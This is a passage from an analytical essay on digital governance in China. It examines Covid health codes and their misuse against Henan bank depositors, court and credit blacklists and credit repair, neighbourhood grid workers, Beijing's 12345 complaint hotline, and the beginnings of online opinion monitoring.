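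Yu discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Ma Yanxin to lower penalties or enforce less intensively where machines detect offences. Yu rejects lower penalties because a camera does not make an offence less harmful, and drivers who expect to be fined are less likely to take risks. This argument is convincing for red lights, where the accident figures support it. It is much weaker for offences that hardly harm anyone, where the rule was bearable because a fine was unlikely.

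A vending ban is a rule of the second kind. It forbids far more vending than most cities want to stop, and gives officers grounds to act when a stall blocks a fire exit or a leader is about to visit. A city that enforces the ban everywhere must either lose the vendors or rewrite the rule, as Nanshan did.

Shanghai's city-management authority limits its camera enforcement to offences that are frequent, visible and easy to judge, such as shops trading outside their walls. These criteria are a sensible test of what a camera can detect, but they don't show whether the city wants the rule enforced every time, since a widow selling dumplings on the pavement also commits an offence that is visible and easy to judge.

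Yu suggests leaving harmless traffic offences out of camera enforcement, or forgiving the first one. Drivers would also get an instant text message so they could move the car before the system recorded an offence. Each of these turns an officer's tolerance into a written setting. A government can do this for parking without embarrassment, because nobody expects it to care about every badly parked car. Doing it for headscarves would be much harder for Iran's government. Officials can ignore violations while the law stays in place, as with China's ban on household farming, but the state could not order cameras to do the same without admitting that it had given up the rule.

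## What went wrong with China's health codes and credit blacklists?

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities introduced health codes, which determined who could enter a shop, board a train or leave home. The city of Hangzhou asked the technology company Alibaba for such a system on 6 February 2020, and Alibaba had it running within four days. Its rival Tencent launched one in Shenzhen on 9 February. By the end of March almost every Chinese city had its own.

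The health codes were partly a response to bad local discretion. *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* (Cong, 2021) describes how, before the codes, community workers visited homes, interviewed residents and issued paper passes, making many errors and risking spreading the virus. Some residential districts expelled travellers from Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, and villagers dug up roads to keep strangers out. The central government wanted a more precise method that would let people go back to work.

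### From data to a colour

A resident opened a small program inside Alipay or WeChat, the payment and messaging apps that most Chinese people have. It asked for a name, a national ID number, an address, any symptoms and the past 14 days' travel. The software combined the answers with data from phone operators, hospitals and public transport, estimated the person's risk of infection, and displayed a colour. The details varied by city, but the usual rules in 2020 were these:

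| Colour | Meaning | Effect | Way back to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low risk | Free movement | Keep reporting before the code expired |
| Yellow | Possible exposure | One week's quarantine | Report normal health for 7 days in a row |
| Red | High risk | Two weeks' quarantine | Report normal health for 14 days in a row |

Inspectors at the entrances to offices, housing compounds and shops let in people with green codes and stopped the rest. In many places visitors also had to scan a code posted at the door, which recorded where they had been.

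The software estimated whether two people might have met, rather than detecting whether they had. Cong points out that this made a code's colour almost impossible to refute, especially as outsiders knew neither the data nor the formula. Cong also found no proper study of how well the codes worked, before or after cities adopted them.

Cities often did not recognise one another's health codes, so a traveller might need several. The director of Hangzhou's data agency blamed local governments' "calculation of self-interest" for their reluctance to share data. Soviet ministries had refused to connect their computers for much the same reason.

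### Wrong colours

*Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Chuncheng Liu, 2021) describes a student in Tianjin whom Liu calls Qiangzi. In mid-March 2020 he showed his phone to the inspector at his housing compound and found that his health code had turned red. As far as he knew, he had not been anywhere risky. The inspector would not let him in, so he climbed over the wall. The hotline operator could file an appeal but could not tell him what was wrong. The code turned green again at two in the morning, and nobody explained why.

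Liu and two assistants interviewed 38 people between April and June 2020. Most were young, and nearly all had green codes at the time, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how often the codes were wrong. But some people described entering false data. A law student with a chronic sore throat reported no symptoms because she feared getting the wrong colour and doubted that the software could tell her condition from Covid. Others typed in random answers because they had to answer the same questions again in every new city. When one passenger asked a bus driver why nobody was checking codes, the driver replied that people had made the information up.

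Later rules affected many more people. In January 2022, shortly before the Winter Olympics, Beijing took green status away from everyone who had bought medicine for a fever, cough or dry throat until they had taken a virus test. This gave people with these symptoms a reason not to buy medicine. Teng (2022) reports that thousands of people discovered they had lost green status when they could not get into offices and shopping malls.

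By October 2022, people in Shenzhen's Bao'an district needed a negative test from the past 24 hours to enter a restaurant or shop. The testing stations in housing compounds were open from 6pm to 10pm. According to *Red, Yellow, Green* (Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, 2023), people who did not register a valid result had their codes turned yellow automatically a few days later, so a code that had once meant possible exposure to the virus could now result from missing a test.

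The software could also crash, as it did in Xi'an after a testing order sent residents rushing to test centres, and again in January 2022, when the city was in lockdown. AFP's *Not easy being green* (2022) mentions hours-long queues outside subway stations. The city quickly fired the official in charge of the technology.

Officials had little reason to make the codes less cautious, because missing a case could end their careers and wrongly quarantining a resident carried no comparable risk. In *China's Covid-19 health code*, Zhang describes officials who did not want to miss any cases because they feared an outbreak or losing their jobs. At first, much of the public seems to have agreed with them, and most of Liu's interviewees worried that inspectors were too lax.

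### At the gate

A health code's colour had no effect unless somebody acted on it. Qiangzi's neighbourhood inspector often did not bother to check residents he knew. At one compound in Shanghai, people who spoke the local dialect could walk straight in. Many supermarkets and small businesses did not check at all, because they wanted customers.

Some exceptions were sensible. One community office could give elderly people without smartphones a paper certificate that let them go out. The grandmother of one of Liu's interviewees left her compound with one, but subway staff accepted only the health code.

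Local officials also made the rule harsher. A journalist who lived near Wuhan got a green code after a month's quarantine, but local government staff told him that the colour came from "big data" and that local policy would decide whether he could go out. They kept him at home for two more weeks. A retired teacher who drove from Harbin to Qingdao to see his children had green codes from both cities, but neighbours reported his Harbin number plate, and five people from the community government came to ask him to quarantine. He had to ask the city's disease control centre to vouch for his code.

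In these cases, gatekeepers mostly eased the rule for people they knew and tightened it for outsiders. They were using local knowledge, such as a person's dialect, but dialect is a poor indicator of whether someone is infected.

Human gatekeepers did not always make exceptions in emergencies. In Xi'an, a hospital refused to admit a pregnant woman promptly because her test result had expired, and she miscarried. Shen and Wang (2023) point out in *Regulating China’s health code system to prepare for future pandemics* that a 2021 notice had made testing compulsory for new inpatients, but Chinese law requires hospitals to treat critically ill patients immediately. The staff therefore had legal grounds to make an exception to the testing rule.

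### The red codes of Henan

In April 2022, several rural banks in central China's Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. A shareholder in one of them had fled after what media reports called serious financial crimes. Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes* puts the frozen deposits at tens of billions of yuan. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand help from regulators.

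In June 2022, depositors who scanned the code at Zhengzhou's main railway station saw their health codes turn red, so they could no longer move about freely, according to *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022). Local staff suggested that the database contained errors. When the state newspaper Global Times contacted the city's hotline, staff replied that the red codes had not come from the city and that it could not deal with them.

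About a week later, an official investigation found that city officials had ordered the red codes. Feng Xianbin headed the social governance department of Zhengzhou's epidemic control centre and was a senior official on the Party's political and legal affairs commission. He and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, had asked two officials who handled social stability and health codes, and a deputy manager at a city data company, to turn depositors' health codes red if they scanned a code in Henan.

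China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives the official count of 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had come to Henan and scanned a code at a venue. The other 871 were outside the province and, according to Shen and Wang, had scanned site codes that other people sent them. The officials were presumably working from a list of names, since infection data could not have singled these people out.

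Feng lost his Party and government posts, and Zhang Linlin received a serious Party warning and a demotion. Of the three who carried out the order, one received a serious demerit and two received demerits. In July, depositors' codes began turning red again, and Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* could not establish why. Thousands of depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that month, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

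At Huashui, the county needed a large work team to pressure protesters, and many of its members barely tried. In Zhengzhou, five people were enough to restrict more than 1,300. An autocrat might like needing fewer people, but this also removed most of those who could have stalled.

The software made the abuse easier to prove, since investigators could count exactly how many people it affected. But they began investigating only after depositors complained online and to the media. State media then led the criticism, according to Pekingnology. The hotline, which should have been the ordinary way to report the problem, had denied that the city was responsible.

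### Misfires and false entries

The student in Tianjin and the depositors in Henan all had red codes that they did not deserve. In Tianjin, an error in either the rule or the data caused this, apparently without anyone intending it. In Henan, officials used their own discretion to turn codes red for reasons unrelated to disease, and the software simply let them do this to people they never met.

The two faults need almost opposite remedies. To help the student quickly, a city needs staff who can change a code's colour by hand after a phone call, which is the kind of power the Zhengzhou officials abused. If nobody can override the software, officials will find the system harder to abuse, but honest mistakes will last longer.

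A city could get some of the benefit of both by recording who changed each code's colour and telling the affected person why. Shen and Wang recommend published rules for changing codes and a right of appeal. Requiring a second official's approval would not have stopped the Henan abuse, because the head of the department and his deputy agreed on it, but an appeal to somebody outside the city government might have.

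### The end of zero-Covid

Any system that sorts people by risk needs a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more infected people but also wrongly restricts more healthy ones. China's "zero-Covid" policy aimed to stop every outbreak, so it pushed the cutoff very low. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that autocracies tend to keep such controls tight until public anger builds up and then loosen them abruptly, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

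In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the restrictions, many holding blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything that could get them arrested. On 7 December the central government announced the broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. People no longer needed a green code to enter shops, use public transport or travel to another city. The authorities detained or pressured some protesters.

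Anastasopoulos and Lian are right about how abrupt the change was, but they blame the software too much. China's leaders chose to tolerate no outbreaks. The protesters were angry mainly about lockdowns, which police and neighbourhood staff could have enforced without phones. The economy was also under strain, and the latest variant spread very easily. The codes probably helped the policy last almost three years, since people with green codes could keep working while others were in quarantine. This may have let the leadership postpone a decision that it then had to make in a hurry.

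Local governments could in principle have loosened the rules gradually and learned from one another, as they had with household farming. Their health codes differed, which shows they had some room to do so. But officials risked dismissal if they relaxed the rules and an outbreak followed, so it was safer for them to keep the rules strict. Replacing the codes with human inspectors would not have changed that incentive.

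The government took the national travel-history code offline on 13 December 2022 and deleted its data. Guangdong shut down several functions of its health code and scheduled their data for destruction. Hainan's code had gained other uses, including bus travel and links to duty-free shops. Beijing merged its code into Jingtong, a program for city services. Shen and Wang oppose abolishing the codes, partly because rebuilding them in a future pandemic would cost money. They want a national law to limit how officials use them.

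### Three kinds of credit record

Businesses in Beijing can now use Jingtong to ask the city's market regulator to clear their bad credit records. People outside China often imagine these records as a single "social credit score", but three separate kinds matter here:

- The court list names people who refuse to comply with court judgments, typically to pay a debt. The Supreme People's Court has published it online since 2013.
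- Agency blacklists name businesses and individuals that have seriously broken the rules of a particular regulator, such as the market or financial regulator.
- The central bank's credit records tell lenders whether a person has repaid loans on time. A late payment normally stays visible for five years.

A creditor who has won a lawsuit asks the court to enforce the judgment. If the court finds that the debtor is refusing to comply, it publishes the debtor's name and a partly hidden ID number on a blacklist. It then shares the entry with other agencies and companies, whose systems block the debtor from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets, among other restrictions. Once the debtor complies, the court should remove the entry.

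China Services Info's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt* describes the scale of the debtor blacklist around 2019. The court had agreements with 60 government entities and shared its data with more than 3,900 banks and financial institutions. Over three years, the list had blocked 19.41 million flights and 5.61 million rail journeys.

The Supreme People's Court reported in March 2026 that 18.85 million debtors had complied under pressure from the blacklist since it began. Some of them would presumably have paid anyway. Other debtors evaded its restrictions. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor in Jiangsu, surnamed Gu, who bought forbidden tickets, made 25 trips abroad and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. A court eventually convicted him.

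### Debtors who cannot pay

Gu had money and hid it, but some debtors fail to pay because they have lost everything. Barring them from fast trains may only make it harder for them to find work and repay their creditors. To tell these debtors from people like Gu, someone has to find out what they really own, and a search of bank accounts would have made Gu look poorer than he was.

Since 2024 the Supreme People's Court has told judges to separate "untrustworthy" debtors from "incapable" ones, according to the news site GMT8 Press. In July 2025 it issued model cases on how to do so, which *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* (2025) discusses. By then the courts had been running the blacklist for more than a decade.

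Courts added 2.457 million debtors to the blacklist in 2024, when the number of people on it fell for the first time in a decade. In 2025 they added 2.34 million and removed 2.67 million through "credit repair", the official term for clearing a record after the person has put things right. A court official called the decline a positive signal that enforcement was working. The decline may also reflect judges listing fewer people because their superiors had asked them to be more selective.

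Human judgement has not made blacklisting reliable. The court admitted that irregular enforcement still happens and is fairly common in some places, because judges have too many cases and too few staff. Lipsky found the same pressures in American welfare offices.

Some records may also be attached to the wrong organisation. Chinese organisations have a unified social credit code, which works like an ID number. 中国政府网's *2024—2025 年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, a government action plan, told agencies to deal with cases in which one organisation had several codes or several organisations shared one. If two companies share a code, a penalty for one can appear on the other's record and, as with the Dutch databases, spread to other agencies. It is unclear how many companies this has harmed.

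### Limits on listing

The centre has also tried to stop agencies from recording too much. 国家发展改革委's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）》的说明* (2025), the planning commission's explanation of a national catalogue, limits public bodies to recording 13 categories of credit information. GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reports that the catalogue's latest edition permits 14. A companion list limits the penalties. Agencies can go beyond the catalogue if a law or central policy document allows it, so the limits bind local governments more tightly than they bind the centre.

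The financial regulator's blacklist rules, which took effect on 1 October 2026, are narrower still. They exclude ordinary breaches and allow listing on only three grounds, one of which is refusing to comply with an official decision despite being able to. The regulator must notify people before listing them and consider their reply. Anyone on the list can apply for early removal after a year if they meet three conditions.

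### Credit repair

Removing a record from one database does not remove it from the others. The planning commission's Credit Repair Measures, in force since 1 April 2026, give people and businesses the right to apply to have a record repaired unless a law or central policy rules it out. Once an agency repairs a record, the national platforms must stop publishing and sharing it, and the bodies that received it must lift the penalties based on it.

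Beijing's market regulator said in August 2026 that companies used to be able to clear a penalty that followed an inspection, but the bad inspection result stayed on their records. The regulator now clears both together. Bankrupt companies had a worse problem, because a bad record could prevent them from completing a reorganisation, which they had to do before they qualified to have the record cleared. They can now ask for the record to be hidden while they carry out the court-approved plan. In the first half of 2026, 285,000 businesses in Beijing had their records repaired.

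The central bank chose a simpler exception. It hid late payments of up to 10,000 yuan each that dated from 2020 to 2025, for anyone who had repaid by 31 March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. In the Beijing area alone, this cleared the records of more than a million borrowers.

This measure, like Shenzhen's second formula for older residents, treats a common problem as a category. It applies regardless of why a borrower paid late, so people who had fallen ill got the same relief as people who had been careless. A single late payment of 10,001 yuan disqualified a borrower, however good the excuse. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* warned in October 2026 that swindlers were charging people for help getting around the 10,000-yuan limit.

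### Who could correct a mistake?

| System | Who could correct it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Health code, misfire | Staff behind the hotline | Overnight for the student in Tianjin |
| Health code, Henan abuse | The officials responsible or their superiors | Some codes within days, though others turned red again in July |
| Court list | The court that made the entry | "Promptly" once the debtor complies |
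| Market regulator's records, Beijing in 2026 | The office that imposed the penalty, for penalties | 7 working days for penalties and the serious blacklist, 2 for the list of irregular businesses, and automatic after a late annual report |
| Financial regulator's blacklist | The regulator | After a year at the earliest, for early removal |
| Central bank's records | The bank's credit reference centre | Up to 30 days for errors in applying the 2026 exception |

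Most of the credit deadlines apply to people who were correctly listed and have since paid or complied. Someone listed by mistake has nothing to repair and instead needs the listing agency to admit its error. The court's figure of 2.67 million removals does not show how many of those people were listed by mistake.

Software handles ordinary credit repair well, because payment leaves a record that the debtor, the creditor and the agency can all check. In Beijing, a company that files its missing annual report comes off the list without having to ask anyone. Inability to pay is much harder to verify, and the courts still rely on judges for that. The student in Tianjin was worse off than either kind of debtor, because nobody would tell him why his code was red and so he could not offer evidence that it was wrong.

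## Can neighbourhood grids and complaint hotlines replace what officials know?

Many of the people who checked health codes at the gates of housing compounds were already part of China's "grid management" system, which divides a city or county into small patches and makes someone responsible for reporting on each. In January 2020, soon after Wuhan's lockdown began, the National Health Commission told local governments to use this system to fight the virus. Grids and complaint hotlines both bring local knowledge into databases that higher levels of government can search, but people still have to supply most of that knowledge.

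### A thousand residents to a grid

The first grids appeared in Beijing's Dongcheng district in 2004, and the Party leadership endorsed the idea for the whole country in 2013. Pei describes the system in *Grid Management*. Each urban community is divided into several grids of about 300 to 500 households, or roughly 1,000 people. In the countryside, a grid is usually a single settlement within an official village. Platforms at the community, subdistrict and district levels collect reports from below.

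By 2020 Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Guangdong, Shandong and Hebei claimed a total of nearly 1.2 million grid workers. Most were probably doing other jobs too. In Dazhou, a city in Sichuan, only 3% were paid full-timers, and many local governments gave the title to existing neighbourhood committee staff, village officials or police assistants. Pei calculates that one full-time worker for every 1,000 people would mean 1.4 million workers, about three-quarters as many as China's uniformed police. At 3,000 yuan a month each, they would cost 50.4 billion yuan a year, and Beijing has not provided dedicated money for them.

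Grid workers tend to be locals. Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*, collected 88 job advertisements for grid workers from 2019 and 2020. Of these, 45 had household registration requirements, which generally favoured locals, and 57 had political requirements, such as loyalty to the Party. Grid workers are contractors rather than civil servants, and no national law defines their powers. Residents often resist when grid workers try to enter their homes.

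### From the doorstep to a closed ticket

Grid workers record the names of the people at each address and details such as their jobs and phone numbers. They also report disputes, crimes and hazards such as a missing manhole cover. Some residents get special attention, including drug users, released prisoners and people who petition the government. In one township in Ningxia, rules from 2019 required each worker to visit at least ten households and report at least one incident every week, and to visit "key petitioners" every day.

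Grid workers can make the simplest reports with just a photograph. Trémon's *Creating Visual and Public Order* describes a grid office in Pine Mansion, a former village in Shenzhen, where 70 workers covered 72 grids averaging 759 residents each. A worker who finds a damaged road sends a photograph of it to the city-management office, which has to deal with the problem within a set time, such as a day.

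Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, combined its complaint channels in one platform in 2019. According to *Making governance agile* (Li, Fan and Nie, 2023), the software merges duplicate reports, assigns each task to an agency, sets a deadline and issues a warning if the agency misses it. If several people keep reporting the same polluted stream, the platform alerts more senior officials. Agencies used to pass some complaints back and forth, such as those about noise, which could be the responsibility of either the environment bureau or the construction authority. The district now publishes a handbook that assigns each type of problem to an agency, and revises it every year. The district reports that the average request takes a sixtieth of the time it used to.

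In a less routine case, an elderly man in Nanjing, Mr Ji, contacted his grid worker because he feared that his mentally ill son might hurt the neighbours. The family could barely afford treatment. The worker checked the facts, spoke to community leaders and brought in grid workers with links to the police and courts. Together they found a hospital that would treat the son at a relatively low cost. Mittelstaedt took the case from the subdistrict's own publicity, which was unlikely to feature a failure, but it shows how much work was needed before anyone could close the ticket. Software could have set a deadline for each step, but the case depended on Ji trusting somebody enough to mention his son.

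### What the form has no field for

Jianyang, in Sichuan, published a list of 135 tasks for its full-time grid workers. Of these, 83 were about spotting and reporting hazards, 25 about collecting basic information and 18 about publicity and mobilisation. Only nine concerned disputes, of which eight were about writing reports and one was about persuasion.

Knowing people matters most when persuading them. In Chengdu, Trémon's collaborator Jessica Wilczak met Aunt Fang, an older cadre who settled disputes among former villagers. Two brothers were fighting over who would inherit their father's flat. Aunt Fang suggested that the elder take the flat and pay the younger, and both accepted. A platform could record the brothers' names and the agreement, but not why they listened to her or how she knew what the younger one would settle for.

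The Party secretary of the neighbouring community was not a former villager and had less personal authority. When she called the police to a domestic dispute, they told her it was a matter for the community, but she and her staff felt they had no legal right to intervene. Both communities belonged to the same grid system, so the difference came mostly from the people working in it.

Residents have reasons to keep some information off the form, and some of what is recorded is false. In Pine Mansion, a child needs a registered tenancy to get a school place, and each address provides only one place every six years. Some landlords refuse tenants a contract to avoid tax, while others give a friend a fake one so that the friend's child can get the place. The register may then show a family who have never lived there. The grid worker may well know this, but earns points for collecting information,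 and correcting the register could upset a landlord whose help the worker needs.

Pine Mansion's workers also do not visit native families because, as the head of the office explained, "we know you're not going to move". The database therefore has the most detail on migrants and the least on the families who own the buildings. An official who grew up there would know more about the owners.

Even so, the records can be useful when the state only needs to find someone. During the pandemic, a court in Beiliu, in Guangxi, used grid workers' data to fill in missing addresses and phone numbers, and delivered 31 summonses it had previously been unable to serve. But Mittelstaedt notes that many grid centres receive faulty or incomplete data, or cannot analyse what they have.

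### Screenshots as proof of work

When superiors cannot see a home visit, they can still count the uploads. This has led to what Chinese officials call "digital formalism", in which officials produce screenshots, clicks and data entries to satisfy a platform instead of doing the work. *Eradicating "Digital Formalism" to Return Grassroots Governance to Practical Effectiveness*, a January 2026 essay by Li Sanhui in a state newspaper, describes officials "photographing work first" and creating a record before they have done anything.

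Quotas make this worse. A worker who has to report an incident every week will report something even if nothing has happened. Pei cites Chinese research from 2020 which found that 90% of the issues rural grid workers reported were trivial or useless. At that rate, a county with 300 rural grids and a quota of one report a week would get about 30 useful reports out of 300 each week. A language model might sort the reports quickly, but it could not recover a serious problem that a worker had left out and replaced with a harmless pothole.

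The central government has been trying to stop this for several years. In December 2023 its internet regulator issued a policy against "fingertip formalism", its term for the problem on mobile phones. According to China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, the complaints behind the policy included that officials had to use several overlapping apps, repeat online the procedures they had already completed on paper, upload screenshots to prove attendance, and keep up with constant messages in work chat groups. The policy called for closing little-used or duplicate apps, and banned forced use and rankings. Shanghai's traffic police closed their separate app in April 2024 and moved its services to a city-wide one. One village official was delighted to have fewer chat groups to monitor and more time to visit struggling residents.

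In August 2024 the central leadership followed with broader rules on reducing the burden on the lowest levels of government. *Formalism eased for grassroots authorities* (Chen, 2025), a state newspaper report, describes some of the results in Cili, a county in Hunan. One official there used to ride an electric bike across the county every Friday to hand in forms to different departments. Staff can now download the data from a shared platform. A report on population changes in one town's 19 villages takes about two minutes instead of most of a day. The deputy director of the county's data centre said the platform saves village officials about six days of work a month.

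Six days is more than a quarter of a working month, and the estimate comes from an organisation with an interest in the platform's success. Still, village officials were plausibly wasting a lot of time copying the same facts onto a different form for each department. The platform saves them this copying, but somebody still has to notice that a family has moved away and update the entry.

Jingmen, a city in Hubei, used software to limit the work that departments hand down to villages and communities. A department that wants help from a village has to state on the platform what it will do itself, what the village will do and what support it will provide. The platform rejects incomplete applications, and villages and communities now have 30% fewer tasks. This may do more to protect local knowledge than another reporting app would, because it leaves officials time to talk to people.

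The campaigns address the symptoms more than the incentive to produce records, which will remain as long as superiors decide promotions and pay partly by looking at them. Officials falsified harvest and growth figures long before they had phones. A time-stamped photograph makes it harder to invent a visit, but it can't show whether the official listened.

### How Beijing's hotline works

Grid workers have to look for problems, whereas hotlines depend on people to report them. Most large Chinese cities have a 12345 hotline for complaints and questions about public services. Beijing uses its hotline to manage officials. Operators answer simple questions and send other requests to the district, subdistrict, city department or state company responsible, which has between two hours and 15 days to act, depending on urgency. The hotline then contacts the caller to ask about the outcome.

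Beijing Municipal Government (2026) lists response, resolution and satisfaction rates as measures of performance. The city ranks subdistricts and townships on these every month, and its leaders review the results with the district Party secretaries. In Shanghai, one subdistrict scores the residents' committees below it. Its staff assessment rules, 闵行区古美路街道办事处's *古美路街道12345市民热线及网格巡查绩效考核办法* (2025), base 70 of a committee's 100 points on the hotline and also count grid patrols.

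In an experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu, threats made county governments more likely to answer requests, which helps to explain why a city would do this. People who described themselves as loyal, long-standing Party members were no more likely than others to get an answer. The threat of collective action also made counties more likely to answer publicly.

In Beijing, the city receives each hotline complaint before the subdistrict does, so every call acts as a threat to tell a superior. Callers do not need connections or have to intimidate the official themselves. However, the experiment measured whether counties replied, which is easier than solving a problem.

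### What 25.8 million requests are about

Beijing's 12345 hotline received 25.8 million requests in 2025, 6.6% more than in 2024, according to the annual report by the city's government services and data bureau (北京市政务服务和数据管理局, *北京12345市民服务热线2025年度数据分析报告*, 2026). Operators answered 63.6% of them directly and forwarded the other 9.4 million. Of those, about 1.08 million went to subdistricts and townships, only about 4% of all requests.

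Most of the rest had little to do with the neighbourhood. About 7.1 million concerned online businesses, such as ticket sellers, food delivery services and shopping sites. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) explains that many of these companies are registered in Beijing, so people from all over China complain to the city. Chaoyang and Haidian received 40% of the requests that went to districts. That presumably reflects where companies are based as well as where unhappy residents live, so a map of these complaints would not reliably show where people are discontented.

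Residents do use the hotline to report problems that can lead to protests. In 2025 it received 707,000 requests about pay disputes, 276,000 about demolition and relocation, and 264,000 about the running of villages. Requests about pay disputes peaked in January, at 106,000, and fell during the year. A subdistrict official would have known about a few unpaid building crews, but nobody could have seen the monthly pattern across the whole city without such a system.

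The city also uses the data to pick 13 common problems to work on each year. In 2024 it completed 372 tasks and introduced 104 policies to deal with them. After delivery riders in Dongcheng complained about problems such as queuing 20 minutes to swap a flat battery, the district installed more battery cabinets and marked out parking spaces. Officials did not need to understand a rider's working day in advance, because the riders described it themselves.

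Complaints about unpaid wages, demolition, heating and power all fell in 2025. Services may have improved, or some people may have stopped expecting the hotline to help, and the number of calls is not enough to tell which.

### When almost everyone is satisfied

Beijing reports that 97.3% of requests in 2025 were resolved and 97.7% of callers were satisfied. The resolution rate was 53% when the city launched the system in 2019. Other cities report similar satisfaction. Suzhou's hotline, 苏州12345, reported 97.69% satisfaction among the callers it sampled in 2023.

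Some of this improvement is probably real, since a city that chases every complaint will fix more of them. But scores this close to 100% are a poor guide to where services are bad, and they are easy to influence. If a subdistrict gets 300 ratings in a month and matches the city average, about seven callers are dissatisfied. Persuading four of them to change their ratings would raise satisfaction to 99%. Officials could do this by repairing a broken lift, but it might be quicker to bring the caller some fruit and explain that a bad rating would cost a junior colleague a bonus.

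Officials can also become more responsive to whoever complains most. A caller who rings every week about a neighbour's legal extension may take up more of their time than ten families who quietly put up with a leaking sewer. A unit that prevents a problem has no complaint to resolve. In June 2025 China's State Council told hotlines to deal with common problems before people complain, but most published scoring systems still mainly reward handling complaints after they arrive.

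Software removes some opportunities to interfere. China Daily reports that in 2024 the hotline began testing a robot that phones callers to ask whether the office responded, solved the problem and left them satisfied. The robot won't plead for a good rating, but subdistrict staff have had days to do so before it calls. *7年多 北京12345受理约2亿件诉求* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, reports that language models now also write tickets, choose where to send them and check operators' work. The hotline still has 750 seats and more than 1,700 operators.

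Beijing is also an unusually rich city whose leaders care about this system. Zhang Xiaojin, who heads an institute on digital government at Tsinghua University, told 郑 (2026) that many cities still do little more than answer calls and pass them on.

### Who does not call?

People call a hotline only if they know they have a problem, think the government could solve it and are willing to ask. An unregistered migrant in Pine Mansion has good reason not to give the authorities an address. A tenant may not report a dangerous staircase if the landlord could end the tenancy. Some old people whose benefits have stopped will assume the office had a reason. Beijing's figures cover only the requests it received, so they can't show how many people like these never called.

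Grid workers can reach some of the people the hotline misses by knocking on their doors. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* (2023), an essay on how residents see grid workers, argues that it is too simple to treat the services these workers provide as a cover for surveillance. The services also help with surveillance, because residents are more likely to talk to a worker who brought them medicine during a lockdown.

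But the same workers watch people the state considers troublesome, which discourages others from speaking. In Suzhou, grid workers gave the phone numbers and physical descriptions of people likely to make trouble to the city's office in Beijing, which intercepts petitioners. A resident who sees a neighbour receive daily visits after petitioning learns that a serious complaint can bring the same treatment. Calling about a streetlight carries no such risk, so people censor themselves most on the subjects where a ruler most needs early warning.

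Workers also have reason to keep quiet. The Ningxia township penalised workers whose poor performance led to a collective petition or protest. That encourages a worker to visit angry families, but one who fails to calm them may be better off if their anger was never recorded.

### What reaches the platform

The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Problem | Grid worker | Hotline | What can keep it hidden |
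|---|---|---|---|
| Broken streetlight | Reports it with a photograph | Receives calls about it | Very little |
| Unpaid wages | May hear of them | Receives many calls | Hope that the boss will pay, or fear of losing the job |
| Inheritance quarrel | Can record that it exists | Seldom useful | Family pride |
| Unregistered tenant | Finds out if someone opens the door | Unlikely to hear | The landlord's tax bill |
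| Misconduct by a subdistrict leader | Depends on that leader's office for work | Can tell the city | Fear of retaliation |
| Plans for a protest | Is supposed to look for them | Unlikely to hear | The organisers' caution |

Neighbourhood grids and complaint hotlines work well for problems that are visible or that someone is willing to describe, and that fit a category with an office responsible for it. They probably handle these problems better than the officials they supplement. A subdistrict chief could once ignore a broken lift indefinitely, but now the city has a dated record of it. Such records correct some of the officials' failings, since the prefecture that hid most complaints against its own leaders could do so because it controlled the reports.

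A hotline platform improves information only up to the level of government that runs it. Beijing's city government learns about its subdistricts through its hotline, but the national leadership still learns about the city government's own failures largely from what the city chooses to report, or from other sources.

Neither grids nor hotlines have removed the need for informants, because many facts about a neighbourhood exist only in what people say to one another. Cameras can detect an overflowing bin, and by 2022 Pingshan was using 20 algorithms for problems of this kind, but no sensor shows that a quiet family is about to lose its flat to a moneylender. Officials learn that only if someone tells them, which depends on who is asking. Tang's *Grid governance in China's urban middle-class neighbourhoods* found that the state recruited residents there as volunteers. In the Chengdu communities,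 the volunteers were generally Party members, though many of their middle-class neighbours did not know what the grid was for.

Beijing's Pinggu district has gone back to relying more openly on neighbours. Chen Feng (2024), a scholar at Beijing University of Technology, describes a scheme there that builds on the hotline by having residents of small communities discuss and judge local matters. Residents know which family really needs a parking space and who is taking advantage, which a hotline operator across the city would struggle to learn from a phone call.

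A city could use language models to interview callers, fill in the forms and write the weekly report, and might then decide that it needs fewer grid workers. The savings would look large, since so many of the reports are worthless. But cutting a worker who uploads pointless photographs of potholes might also remove the person Mr Ji decided to trust.

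## Can monitoring online opinion give an autocrat early warning?

A government hotline collects complaints only from people who call it. Far more people complain to one another online, so Chinese governments also monitor what they post. If this works, leaders could learn that a city is close to protest even when no official tells them.

### From a post to a report

Monitoring starts with collecting posts. Between 2009 and 2013, a company called Weibook collected them from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. It downloaded posts at least daily from the group of users with the most followers and weekly from the group with the fewest, so it caught some posts before censors deleted them.

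Software then sorts the posts by subject, place, tone and likely political sensitivity, and raises an alert when one kind suddenly becomes common. Staff read the flagged posts and write a report for their leaders. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes leaked material on the monitoring systems that China exports. Analysts using these systems review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity, according to the material.

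In China, every level of government has internet monitors, including propaganda departments like the one whose emails Pan and Chen studied. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, runs a public opinion monitoring agency. Private platforms do most of the censoring on instructions from national offices. Since March 2022 the national internet regulator has also required large platforms to register details of any recommendation software that could affect public opinion.

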